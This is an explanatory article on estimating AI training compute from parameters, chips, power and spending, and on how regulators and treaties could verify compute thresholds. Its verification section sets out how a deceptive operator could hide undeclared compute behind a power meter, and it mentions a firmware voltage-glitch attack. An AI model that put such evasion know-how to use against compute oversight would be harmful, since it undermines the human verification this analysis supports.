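# Estimating AI training compute from power, chip counts and spending

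## Training compute and the steps that lead to it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single multiplication or addition of the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. Totals for large language models reach 10^24 FLOP and beyond. Most leading developers do not publish their totals, so outsiders estimate them from evidence such as the electricity a data centre draws, the number of chips a company has, or the money it spends. Converting any of these into a number of operations takes several steps, and each step adds error.

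Researchers first collected training compute figures to follow the field's progress, but laws now depend on them too. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose, with the duties that follow, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or images. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the Commission and assess the model for systemic risks, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In California, the debate over the AI safety law SB 53 centered on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Several proposed international agreements also depend on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would let developers publish new algorithms freely because monitors would watch every cluster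 of chips large enough to exploit them, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong.

### What the computers do

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first and oldest stage, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next predictions. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act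 as helpful assistants in this stage.

Inference means running a trained model without changing its parameters. This happens whenever a user asks a chatbot a question, but reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. In the main reinforcement learning run for its model Beam, the AI company Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips for inference for every chip that updated the parameters, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

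The chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which perform enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. A chip's peak speed, its theoretical maximum in FLOP/s, depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Calculations with fewer bits are less precise but faster, and going from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100 reaches close to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. The H100's 8-bit speed also serves as a unit, the H100-equivalent, for adding up the capacity of different makes of chip.

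No large training run sustains the peak speed. Utilization, often abbreviated MFU (for "model FLOP utilization"), is the fraction that the run achieves:

$$\text{utilization} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP required per token}}{\text{peak speed}}$$

The numerator of model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model itself requires, so it excludes work that the chips repeat to save memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that a chip can also look fully busy while its MFU is low, because the bottleneck is moving data between memory and processors.

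### Counting from the model

One way to calculate training compute starts from the model and its data. This is the operation count:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and the factor of 6 is easy to derive.

Most parameters are weights in large grids, or matrices. To process a token, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a forward pass, in which the model reads a token and makes its prediction, costs about 2N. (Some authors count a multiply-and-add as one operation, which halves every figure. Chip makers usually count it as two, and the estimates here follow them.)

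The backward pass works out how each parameter should change. One layer of the model can be written as y = Wx, where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the grid of weights and y the list of outgoing numbers. The layer above supplies an error signal, δ, which gives how much the prediction error would change with each element of y. The software uses δ in two computations. For every weight, it multiplies the matching elements of δ and x and adds the result to a total for the batch, which gives the direction in which to move the weight. It also multiplies δ by the weights to get the error signal for the layer below. Each computation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, about as much compute as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token, and the two passes together take about 6N. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on the design of large models, breaks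 down the 6 in the same way. Updating the weights adds almost no compute, because it happens once per batch, and early in Beam's pre-training a batch held about 50 million tokens.

The formula leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with earlier ones. The compute it needs per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues' more detailed count adds 2 × layers × text length × width per token to the forward pass for attention, where width is the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token. For a model of standard proportions, this is small compared with 2N as long as the text is much shorter than 12 times the width. So far the omission has mattered little. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap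 of about 6%. Reflection estimates that attention accounts for about 2% of Beam's pre-training compute. If developers trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more, the short formula would no longer be adequate.

N needs more care. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain a large number of parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The remaining experts do no arithmetic for that token, forward or backward, so only the active parameters belong in N. Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token, according to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Beam is far more lopsided: it uses 8 of the 256 experts in each such layer, and 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters. Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens,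 so the operation count is

$$6 \times (23.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (23.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Anyone who put in the total number of parameters by mistake would get 7.2 × 10^25, which is 21 times too much.

This figure covers pre-training alone. Erben and colleagues recommend applying the formula separately to each training stage. In reinforcement learning, inference has to be counted differently, because generating a token takes only a forward pass, 2N, while learning from it takes another 6N. The figure could leave out a large amount of compute for Beam, whose main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip-days of pre-training.

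### Counting from the hardware

The other way, the hardware count, requires no knowledge of the model's design:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{utilization}$$

The standard account of the two methods is *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Sevilla and colleagues, published in 2022 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. It drew largely on OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that had already used both methods on well-known systems. The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

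Amodei and Hernandez's estimate for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is a good small example. Its developers reported training it on two GPUs for five to six days. With the peak speed from the specifications and an assumed utilization of 33%, the hardware count gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. The operation count gives 4.7 × 10^17. Such close agreement shouldn't generally be expected, and Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3. When Sevilla and colleagues ran both methods on several models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. However, the developers of all these systems had described them in enough detail to allow both counts, so the agreement supports the formulas but doesn't show that an outsider can guess the inputs accurately.

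Beam shows how much an estimate depends on its inputs. Reflection pre-trained it on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days and gives each chip's peak speed in BF16 as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed throughout, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. However, utilization averaged 18% while the run was executing, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that survived in the finished model. The rest was lost to crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster. Applying both percentages gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, within 10% of the operation count. This match mostly confirms that the bookkeeping is consistent, because Reflection calculated utilization from 6N operations per token. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but assumed 40% utilization, an ordinary guess for a large run, would have estimated 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times too high and enough to put the pre-training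 total above the EU's threshold.

Epoch AI prefers the operation count wherever the details are available, because utilization is hard to guess. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, an estimate in which utilization is the main unknown still gets the best confidence grade. That grade means the estimator thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the middle value and triple it. Erben and colleagues instead recommend the hardware count for regulators, because it works for any training technique and does not require a developer to disclose its model's design. I think the two preferences are compatible only because Epoch AI works from whatever developers have published, while a regulator can demand records of utilization.

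### What an outsider has to work with

For a closed model, N and D are usually trade secrets. Laboratories tend to keep training compute confidential for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Erben and colleagues judge architecture and the size of the training data to be even more sensitive than utilization. Neither leaves a trace outside the company, whereas hardware does, because data centres need grid connections, chips have sellers, and cloud providers know what they rent out. An outsider therefore usually has to estimate compute from the hardware, and often has to infer even the number of chips.

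Starting from electricity, the whole chain is

$$C = \frac{P}{\text{PUE} \times w} \times F \times U \times T \times s$$

where

- P is facility power, the electricity that the whole data centre draws, in watts;
- PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is facility power divided by IT power, the part that reaches the computing equipment (cooling takes much of the rest);
- w is the IT power per chip, in watts, including the chip's share of the server around it;
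- F is the peak speed of one chip in the number format of the training run, in FLOP/s;
- U is utilization;
- T is the duration of the run, in seconds;
- s is the run share, the fraction of the facility's compute that goes into training this one model.

The fraction at the front gives the number of chips. Epoch AI uses the same relation in reverse to work out a training run's power draw from a known number of chips. If the chip count is already known, it can replace the fraction, and s becomes the share of those chips' work that went into the model. Dividing the cost of hardware by the price of a chip also gives a number of chips, while dividing a rental bill by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, which cover both the number of chips and the time. Every factor multiplies or divides, so if one is off by a factor of 2 and the others are right, the answer is also off by a factor of 2.

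Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and uses only H100s. With a PUE of 1.08, about 93 megawatts reach the computing equipment. An H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips, or 1,275 watts per chip, so the site has roughly 73,000 chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, they perform about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If half of that went into one model, its training compute was 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just above California's threshold of 10^26. If a third did, its training compute was 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold, even though the site used the same amount of electricity.

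## Three views on what outside estimates can support

Outsiders cannot see the run share. How much this matters depends on what a regulator wants from the estimate, and people who work on enforcing compute limits disagree about that. Some would rely on physical observation of power and chips for much of the enforcement. Others want records from developers, cloud providers or the chips themselves, and would use outside estimates to check those records. A third group thinks better measurement would not help much, because training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

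Some researchers have contributed to more than one side. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher, co-wrote major texts on physical observation and on record-keeping, as well as a standard defence of compute thresholds. Mauricio Baker, lead author of the main study on physical observation, later co-wrote a paper measuring how little can be proved from power readings.

### Watching the hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, is the main study. It considers a case in which rival states have agreed on rules for AI but do not trust each other to keep them. It assesses which of the things needed for AI development an inspector could account for without inspecting everything else. Training data and algorithms take up almost no space. High-end AI chips fill large buildings and have few other uses. Electricity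 has many other uses, but it is also hard to conceal in bulk, and large AI data centres often have their own substations or sit next to power plants. An operator could build underground or under water, where satellites might miss the site, but that would probably cost more and involve more people who might reveal it.

Baker and colleagues also ask for little precision. They want to oversee "large-scale" computing, which they describe as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, but they decline to set an exact threshold. A slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time, and small differences in training compute tend to go with small differences in performance. By this reasoning, enforcing a limit requires a bound on compute, and an exact figure would add little.

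A chip count can show that a small operator could not have reached a compute threshold, even when its utilization and run share are unknown. An H100 running continuously at full 16-bit speed performs about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so an operator with fewer than about 3,200 of them (about 1,600 if it trains in 8 bits) cannot reach 10^26 FLOP in that time. The bound is much less useful for a large operator. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization passes 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so its chip count shows that the operator could have crossed the threshold, but not whether it did.

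To close that gap, Baker and colleagues propose what they call compute accounting. The operator confidentially declares its workloads, and inspectors re-run random samples of them on computers that both sides trust. Meters then help to establish whether the declared work explains all the time the chips were busy. In one variant,

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{best achievable utilization}}$$

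Suppose an operator declares 10^25 FLOP of 16-bit training on H100s, and inspectors take 50% as the best achievable utilization. The declared training would account for 5.6 million chip-hours. If the meters show 8 million, the remaining 2.4 million would be enough for more than 4 × 10^24 additional FLOP. But if an honest operator managed only 40% utilization, a fifth of its chip-hours would look suspicious. At the 18% that Reflection reported for Beam, almost two thirds would. Baker and colleagues recognize this problem, and say that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% across workloads, hardware and software. They propose estimating what is achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping operators achieve it, which already requires a good deal of cooperation.

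In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out that on-chip logs and counters require trust in hardware that the operator controls, whereas an inspector can clamp a power meter to an input cable and secure it against tampering. In simulations, their method detects the regular rhythm of a large training run. Detecting that rhythm does not measure how much compute the run uses, a question they took up separately.

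Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how many undeclared operations an operator could hide behind a given energy total. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip keeps them and the voltage it runs at. The operator chooses all of these, and the meter sees none of them. An inspector has to accept any total that honest work could explain at its most expensive. A cheat can do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the difference:

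$$C_{\text{hidden}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\, C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Here r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy that a declared operation could take, r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation could take, and ΔE is the uncertainty about energy spent on anything other than computing. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, but running it at lower precision weakens this limit. If declared 16-bit work fills half the time, hidden 8-bit work at twice the speed can fit as many operations into the other half as the chip could have done in 16 bits over the whole period.

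With energy costs measured on Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case for hidden computation was 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. This assumes that every unknown favours a cheating operator at once. A schedule designed to match the energy of honest work still hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. The worst case fell to 0.059 times the maximum when inspectors could re-run the declared work under observed operating conditions and place the tightest restrictions on the operator. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone "constrain compute weakly".

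These figures assume that the operator is trying to deceive the inspector, that the inspector has a perfect meter, and that the work the operator declared really ran. A company that is merely secretive has no reason to arrange its computations to fool a meter, so its power draw is better evidence than the figures suggest. How much a regulator can rely on physical observation for enforcement depends a lot on which kind of operator it expects to face.

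Baker and colleagues think sensors outside the chip are best suited to situations where "significant error bars are acceptable". Small error bars might require one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of devices. They treat satellite images, and readings that only distinguish training from inference, as supplements. They also propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, since large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. In their scheme, physical measurements serve mainly to confirm that a declaration leaves nothing out. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, similarly suggests, after experiments on a single chip, that checking declarations against outside sensors might be practical.

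### Asking for records

If enforcement needs declarations anyway, a regulator could start with them. Erben and colleagues take roughly this approach, though they were writing about a law already in force rather than a possible treaty. They separate the problem of a developer understating its training compute from that of a developer not reporting a large run at all.

To guard against understatement, they would require every developer to report both an operation count and a hardware count, and would treat a large gap between the two as a warning. They suggest that developers give first notice once they have decided how much compute a run will get, typically three to four weeks before it starts, then report in more detail after training and again when the model is final. The first notice would include the number and type of chips, the planned duration, the expected utilization and the model's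 basic design.

Two figures from the same source can agree and both be wrong. If a developer halved both its reported number of training tokens and its reported utilization, the two resulting compute counts would match, but each would be half the true value. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates would notice nothing wrong, except perhaps low utilization. To detect the error, the regulator would need the logs behind the figures or evidence from a third party. Cloud providers could supply such evidence, because they hold data about their customers' workloads from which they could estimate the size of a run. Erben and colleagues want providers to be required to identify customers who rent more than a set amount of compute, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. They add that the AI Act does not clearly give the authorities power to demand either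 the workload data or the customer identification, and that providers may object on grounds of confidentiality. Cloud providers also can't supply this evidence when a developer trains in its own data centres.

Outside evidence is more useful for detecting training runs that nobody reports. Erben and colleagues propose a database of large clusters and their owners, so that a regulator would know whom to question. They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This second check is less reliable because it depends on a link between compute and ability that they say is weakening.

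Suppose an operator declares that 80% of a site's compute goes to inference, when the whole site is actually training one model. The true training compute is five times the declared amount, but the number of chips and the spending on hardware are the same either way. Correcting this error requires a record of what the chips were doing, because even a perfect chip count would not reveal it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that would verify AI chips' work from within the hardware, for use in agreements between states that share no trusted intermediary. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could read all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. The guarantee processors would sign statements about their chips' work and combine them across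 a cluster into a single claim, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. The developer would not have to reveal the exact number or anything else about the model. Any attempt to open an enclosure would erase the secret key that its guarantee processor needs to produce valid signatures.

A working version would replace most of the chain of conversions from power to compute. The devices would count the operations and record which model they belonged to, so nobody would have to guess the number format, the utilization or the run share. Someone would still have to find the chips that lack the device.

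It would also take years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the processor into all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for roughly another three or four. Together, that is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers began now, the new chips would take over some time between 2030 and 2034. They also consider the faster option of attaching the processor to existing chips, for instance by replacing the card that connects a chip to the network. New firmware or software would be faster still, but would rely on the chips' existing, limited security. One known attack on firmware briefly disturbs the chip's voltage as the chip checks whether the firmware is genuine.

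Baker and colleagues agree that on-chip records could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but they doubt the records would be secure. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading chip makers. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nobody can yet count compute from on-chip records, so only less precise measurements are available for now.

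### Whether compute is still worth measuring

Both groups assume that training compute is worth estimating. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind question this in a 2025 essay. They write that when the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training compute fairly reliably produced a more capable model. They give three reasons why total training compute has since become less informative.

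Some training operations now improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, scored 77% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. On hard mathematics problems it scored 95% against 50%. The essay puts the extra reinforcement learning at probably less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and part of the gain comes from o1 thinking for longer before it answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison of one model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

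Another reason is that important computing happens outside the training run that regulators usually count. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, so it benefits from compute counted towards the large model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. Developers also train on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as all of pre-training. The AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data towards the total, but an estimate from the power draw of the site where phi-4 trained would not include it, even if the power were measured accurately.

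The last reason is that a finished model with a web browser, coding tools or more time to think can do more without further training. The essay's example is Anthropic's Claude Code.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, had already answered the general form of this objection. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They argue that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. The safety measures required of the developer should then depend on evaluations of the model, not on its FLOP total. A filter has to work early and cheaply, and compute is suitable because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a third party can check it without seeing the model. Capability tests and risk assessments are better proxies, but they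 come later and cost more. Another possible measure, the number of users, is unknown before release.

Part of that defence is now out of date. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew. They also cited estimates that later-stage techniques could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The figure for R1-Zero, a fifth, is above that 14%, and Beam's reinforcement learning used more chip-days than its pre-training. Heim has since co-written the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting by default all computing that directly contributes to changes in the parameters.

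A compute threshold can still serve as a filter after the change in what to count. Erben and colleagues would use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. Epoch AI and its co-authors concede that frontier capabilities will probably keep appearing among the models with the most compute, and that a threshold could still show which ones deserve scrutiny. But they worry that it may become less reliable even for this if the counted operations contribute less and less to what makes models capable. The filter would most obviously miss a strong model distilled from a larger one with little compute. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but the Commission must first notice the model by some other means.

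So the objection limits what a regulator may conclude from a FLOP total, but the regulator can still use the total to help decide which models to examine.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, three about facts and one about the purpose of a threshold.

The bounds that can clear a small operator, and any database of clusters, depend on whether an outsider can establish how many chips a site or company has. Even signed counts from every known chip would prove little about a company that had other chips elsewhere.

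Compute accounting needs a fairly narrow range for utilization, the share of those chips' peak capacity that does useful work. Otherwise, honest operators will keep failing the check. Those who prefer records would have the developer report its utilization and would then compare the figure with logs. Outside estimates can do without those logs if utilization turns out to be similar across large training runs, but Beam's 18% is a reason to doubt that it is.

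Neither a chip count nor a bill shows how much compute went into one model, because a company can divide the same chips among several training runs, experiments and users. Distillation and synthetic data also make a model's training compute harder to define, because some of the compute that the law assigns to the model may have run on another company's hardware.

How much error a threshold can tolerate depends on what happens to a developer that crosses it. If the developer only has to notify a regulator and run some tests, a mistaken estimate creates paperwork, and an outside figure that is wrong by a factor of 2 or 3 may be good enough to start an inquiry. If crossing the threshold means a fine or a treaty breach, the accused will dispute every factor in the calculation. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as checking against half the agreed limit, so that several small violations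 cannot add up to a large one. The European Commission asks developers, who have all the records, for estimates within 30%. An outside estimate would need to be reasonably close to that accuracy before a regulator could rely on it alone.

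## From megawatts to a number of chips

A published figure for a data centre's power can mean what the developer plans, what the authorities have permitted, what the grid connection can deliver, or what the site actually draws. These amounts often differ by more than any error in the later steps from power to chips.

### Plans, connections and running loads

Texas keeps unusually good records of how plans for large loads turn out. *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026), a presentation by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, reports that about 438 gigawatts of large loads were seeking a connection there in May 2026, about 89% of which were data centres. Past requests suggest that much of this demand will never materialize. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, told ERCOT's board that data centres due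 to start between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power they had requested. New large loads of all kinds started about 220 days late on average.

ERCOT applies a further discount to projects that have no signed contract, only a letter of support from an officer of the local utility. Of the load in such projects that was due in 2024, 55.4% was running by February 2025. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) multiplies the two percentages and so counts a 100-megawatt data centre of this type as 27.6 megawatts. That may be too low, since a late or half-empty data centre could lower both percentages, but the unadjusted request is clearly a poor guide to actual power use.

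Figures from Virginia show a similar gap even for sites that already have a connection. Blackwell (2026), who runs the data centre business of the utility Dominion Energy, reported contracts for 47 gigawatts as of July 2025. Of this, 30.1 gigawatts was for engineering studies, which don't oblige the customer to build, and 7.1 was for projects under construction. The remaining 9.8 gigawatts was for data centres already connected, but Dominion's data centres drew only 4 gigawatts when demand on its system peaked in 2025. An outsider's estimate of power use could be about 2.5 times too high if it used the figure for connected sites, or about 12 times too high if it used the total.

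Company announcements need the same care. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a commitment to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, about five times what the company had running at the end of 2025.

Official figures can also be too low. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said it was supplying 150 megawatts to Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. A month earlier, photographs from an aircraft had shown 35 gas turbines at the site, where permits allowed 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The utility's figure would not have included any electricity the turbines generated, and the permits covered fewer than half of them.

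### From the site to the computers

The average data centre has a PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.52, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), a summary of the industry group's annual survey. The average is 1.36 when weighted by site size, and large new sites routinely report 1.3 or less. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025.

These are averages over a year. An estimate that starts from a site's maximum capacity needs the ratio of the two capacities, or peak PUE, which tends to be higher because the cooling system must handle hot summer days. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its data centre dataset, gives a default peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

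Dividing facility power by 1.2 instead of 1.4 to get IT power changes the answer by 17%. Skipping the conversion because it's unclear which kind of power a source reports is a worse mistake, since facility power is 20% to 50% higher than IT power across the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers.

### From the computers to the chips

The next step divides IT power by the power that each chip accounts for:

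$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{server power per chip} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and fans in the same server. The IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches and storage. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for one of its systems.

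With this overhead, a 100-megawatt site with a PUE of 1.08 can power about 64,000 H100s, down from 73,000 without it. If the PUE is 1.4 instead, the number with overhead falls to about 49,000.

The type of chip matters more than either factor. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) for Nvidia's H100, its successor the GB200, and Amazon's Trainium2. IT power per chip includes the overhead.

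| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per megawatt | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 W | 690 | 1.00 | 690 |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 480 | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 1,150 | 0.66 | 750 |

A megawatt runs fewer GB200s than H100s, but together those GB200s have about 1.76 times the computing capacity. Someone who knew a site's IT power exactly but mistook one chip for the other would misestimate its capacity by that factor. The effect can be large even within a single site. For a Google data centre in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates a present capacity of 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts for late 2028. Power would rise by two thirds, and capacity would rise to 4.5 times its present level.

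When the chips in a building are unknown, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about one quarter before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

Product names and data sheets can introduce errors of a factor of 2. Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a module containing two B200 chips, so a report of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience it usually means 50,000, and the GB200 figures above are per chip. Nvidia's data sheets also tend to quote speeds that assume half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. Most training doesn't meet that condition, so the usable peak speed is half the quoted figure.

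### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar, put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Friar didn't say whether these figures were for IT power or facility power. In September 2026 Epoch AI converted the 2025 figure, which it took to describe the end of the year, into H100-equivalents.

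The calculation first adjusts the 1,900-megawatt figure for three uncertainties. OpenAI seems to round to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true value could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower. Epoch AI also assigns a 90% chance that the figure means IT power and a 10% chance that it means facility power. If it means facility power, the model divides it by a PUE of roughly 1.1 to 1.7. Another factor, with a 90% interval of 0.90 to 1.20, allows for errors in OpenAI's own total. After these adjustments, the middle estimate is 1,950 megawatts of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

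Epoch AI favours IT power because the technology industry quotes it more often and because the other reading would give a "surprisingly low" figure of just over 1 million H100-equivalents. The second reason is a little circular, because it uses an expectation about the answer to decide what an input means. If that expectation came from other evidence about OpenAI's fleet, the close match with Epoch AI's spending-based estimate is weaker confirmation than it looks.

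The next step is to estimate which chips the power feeds. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes they stay in the fleet for years and that each year's additions resemble what Nvidia was selling. The model divides the new megawatts among products in proportion to the total power needed by the units sold of each. If Nvidia had sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, 100 new megawatts would split 60 to 40. The model also allows for a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation. A longer delay means fewer GB200s in the fleet by the end of 2025, and therefore less computing capacity per megawatt.

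Finally, the model converts each product's share into chips. It uses server power of 1,275 watts per H100 and 1,833 watts per GB200, and multiplies each by the overhead of 1.14 (range 1.00 to 1.35). The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

A rough version is easy to check by hand. Epoch AI's simplified mix for the end of 2025 has 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every chip of the GB200's. One such group draws 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts and supplies 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents, which makes about 945 per megawatt. Then

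$$1{,}950\ \text{MW} \times 945 \approx 1.84\ \text{million H100-equivalents}$$

This is 6% above the model's result, partly because the simplified mix leaves out the older, less efficient A100s. It corresponds to about 1.1 million physical chips. The same power would have given 1.34 million H100-equivalents if the whole fleet had been H100s, and 2.36 million if it had been GB200s. The GB200 figure lies outside the 90% interval, so the interval depends heavily on the assumption that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles that of Nvidia's sales.

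The interval runs from 28% below the middle value to 26% above it, which is narrow for an outside estimate. Much of the range below the middle value comes from the 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power. The interval doesn't cover the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably left these chips out, and they could add as much as about 25%. The interval also applies only to a single date. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady rate from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, it averaged only about 1.1 gigawatts over 2025, so an estimate for a training run in the middle of the year would need a lower number.

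Epoch AI had to base its Anthropic estimate on a rival's figure, from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI widened this to a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, but raising the assumed share of power used by Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%. The result is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million, or a factor of about 1.4 either way. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the power figure.

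### Estimating power from outside the fence

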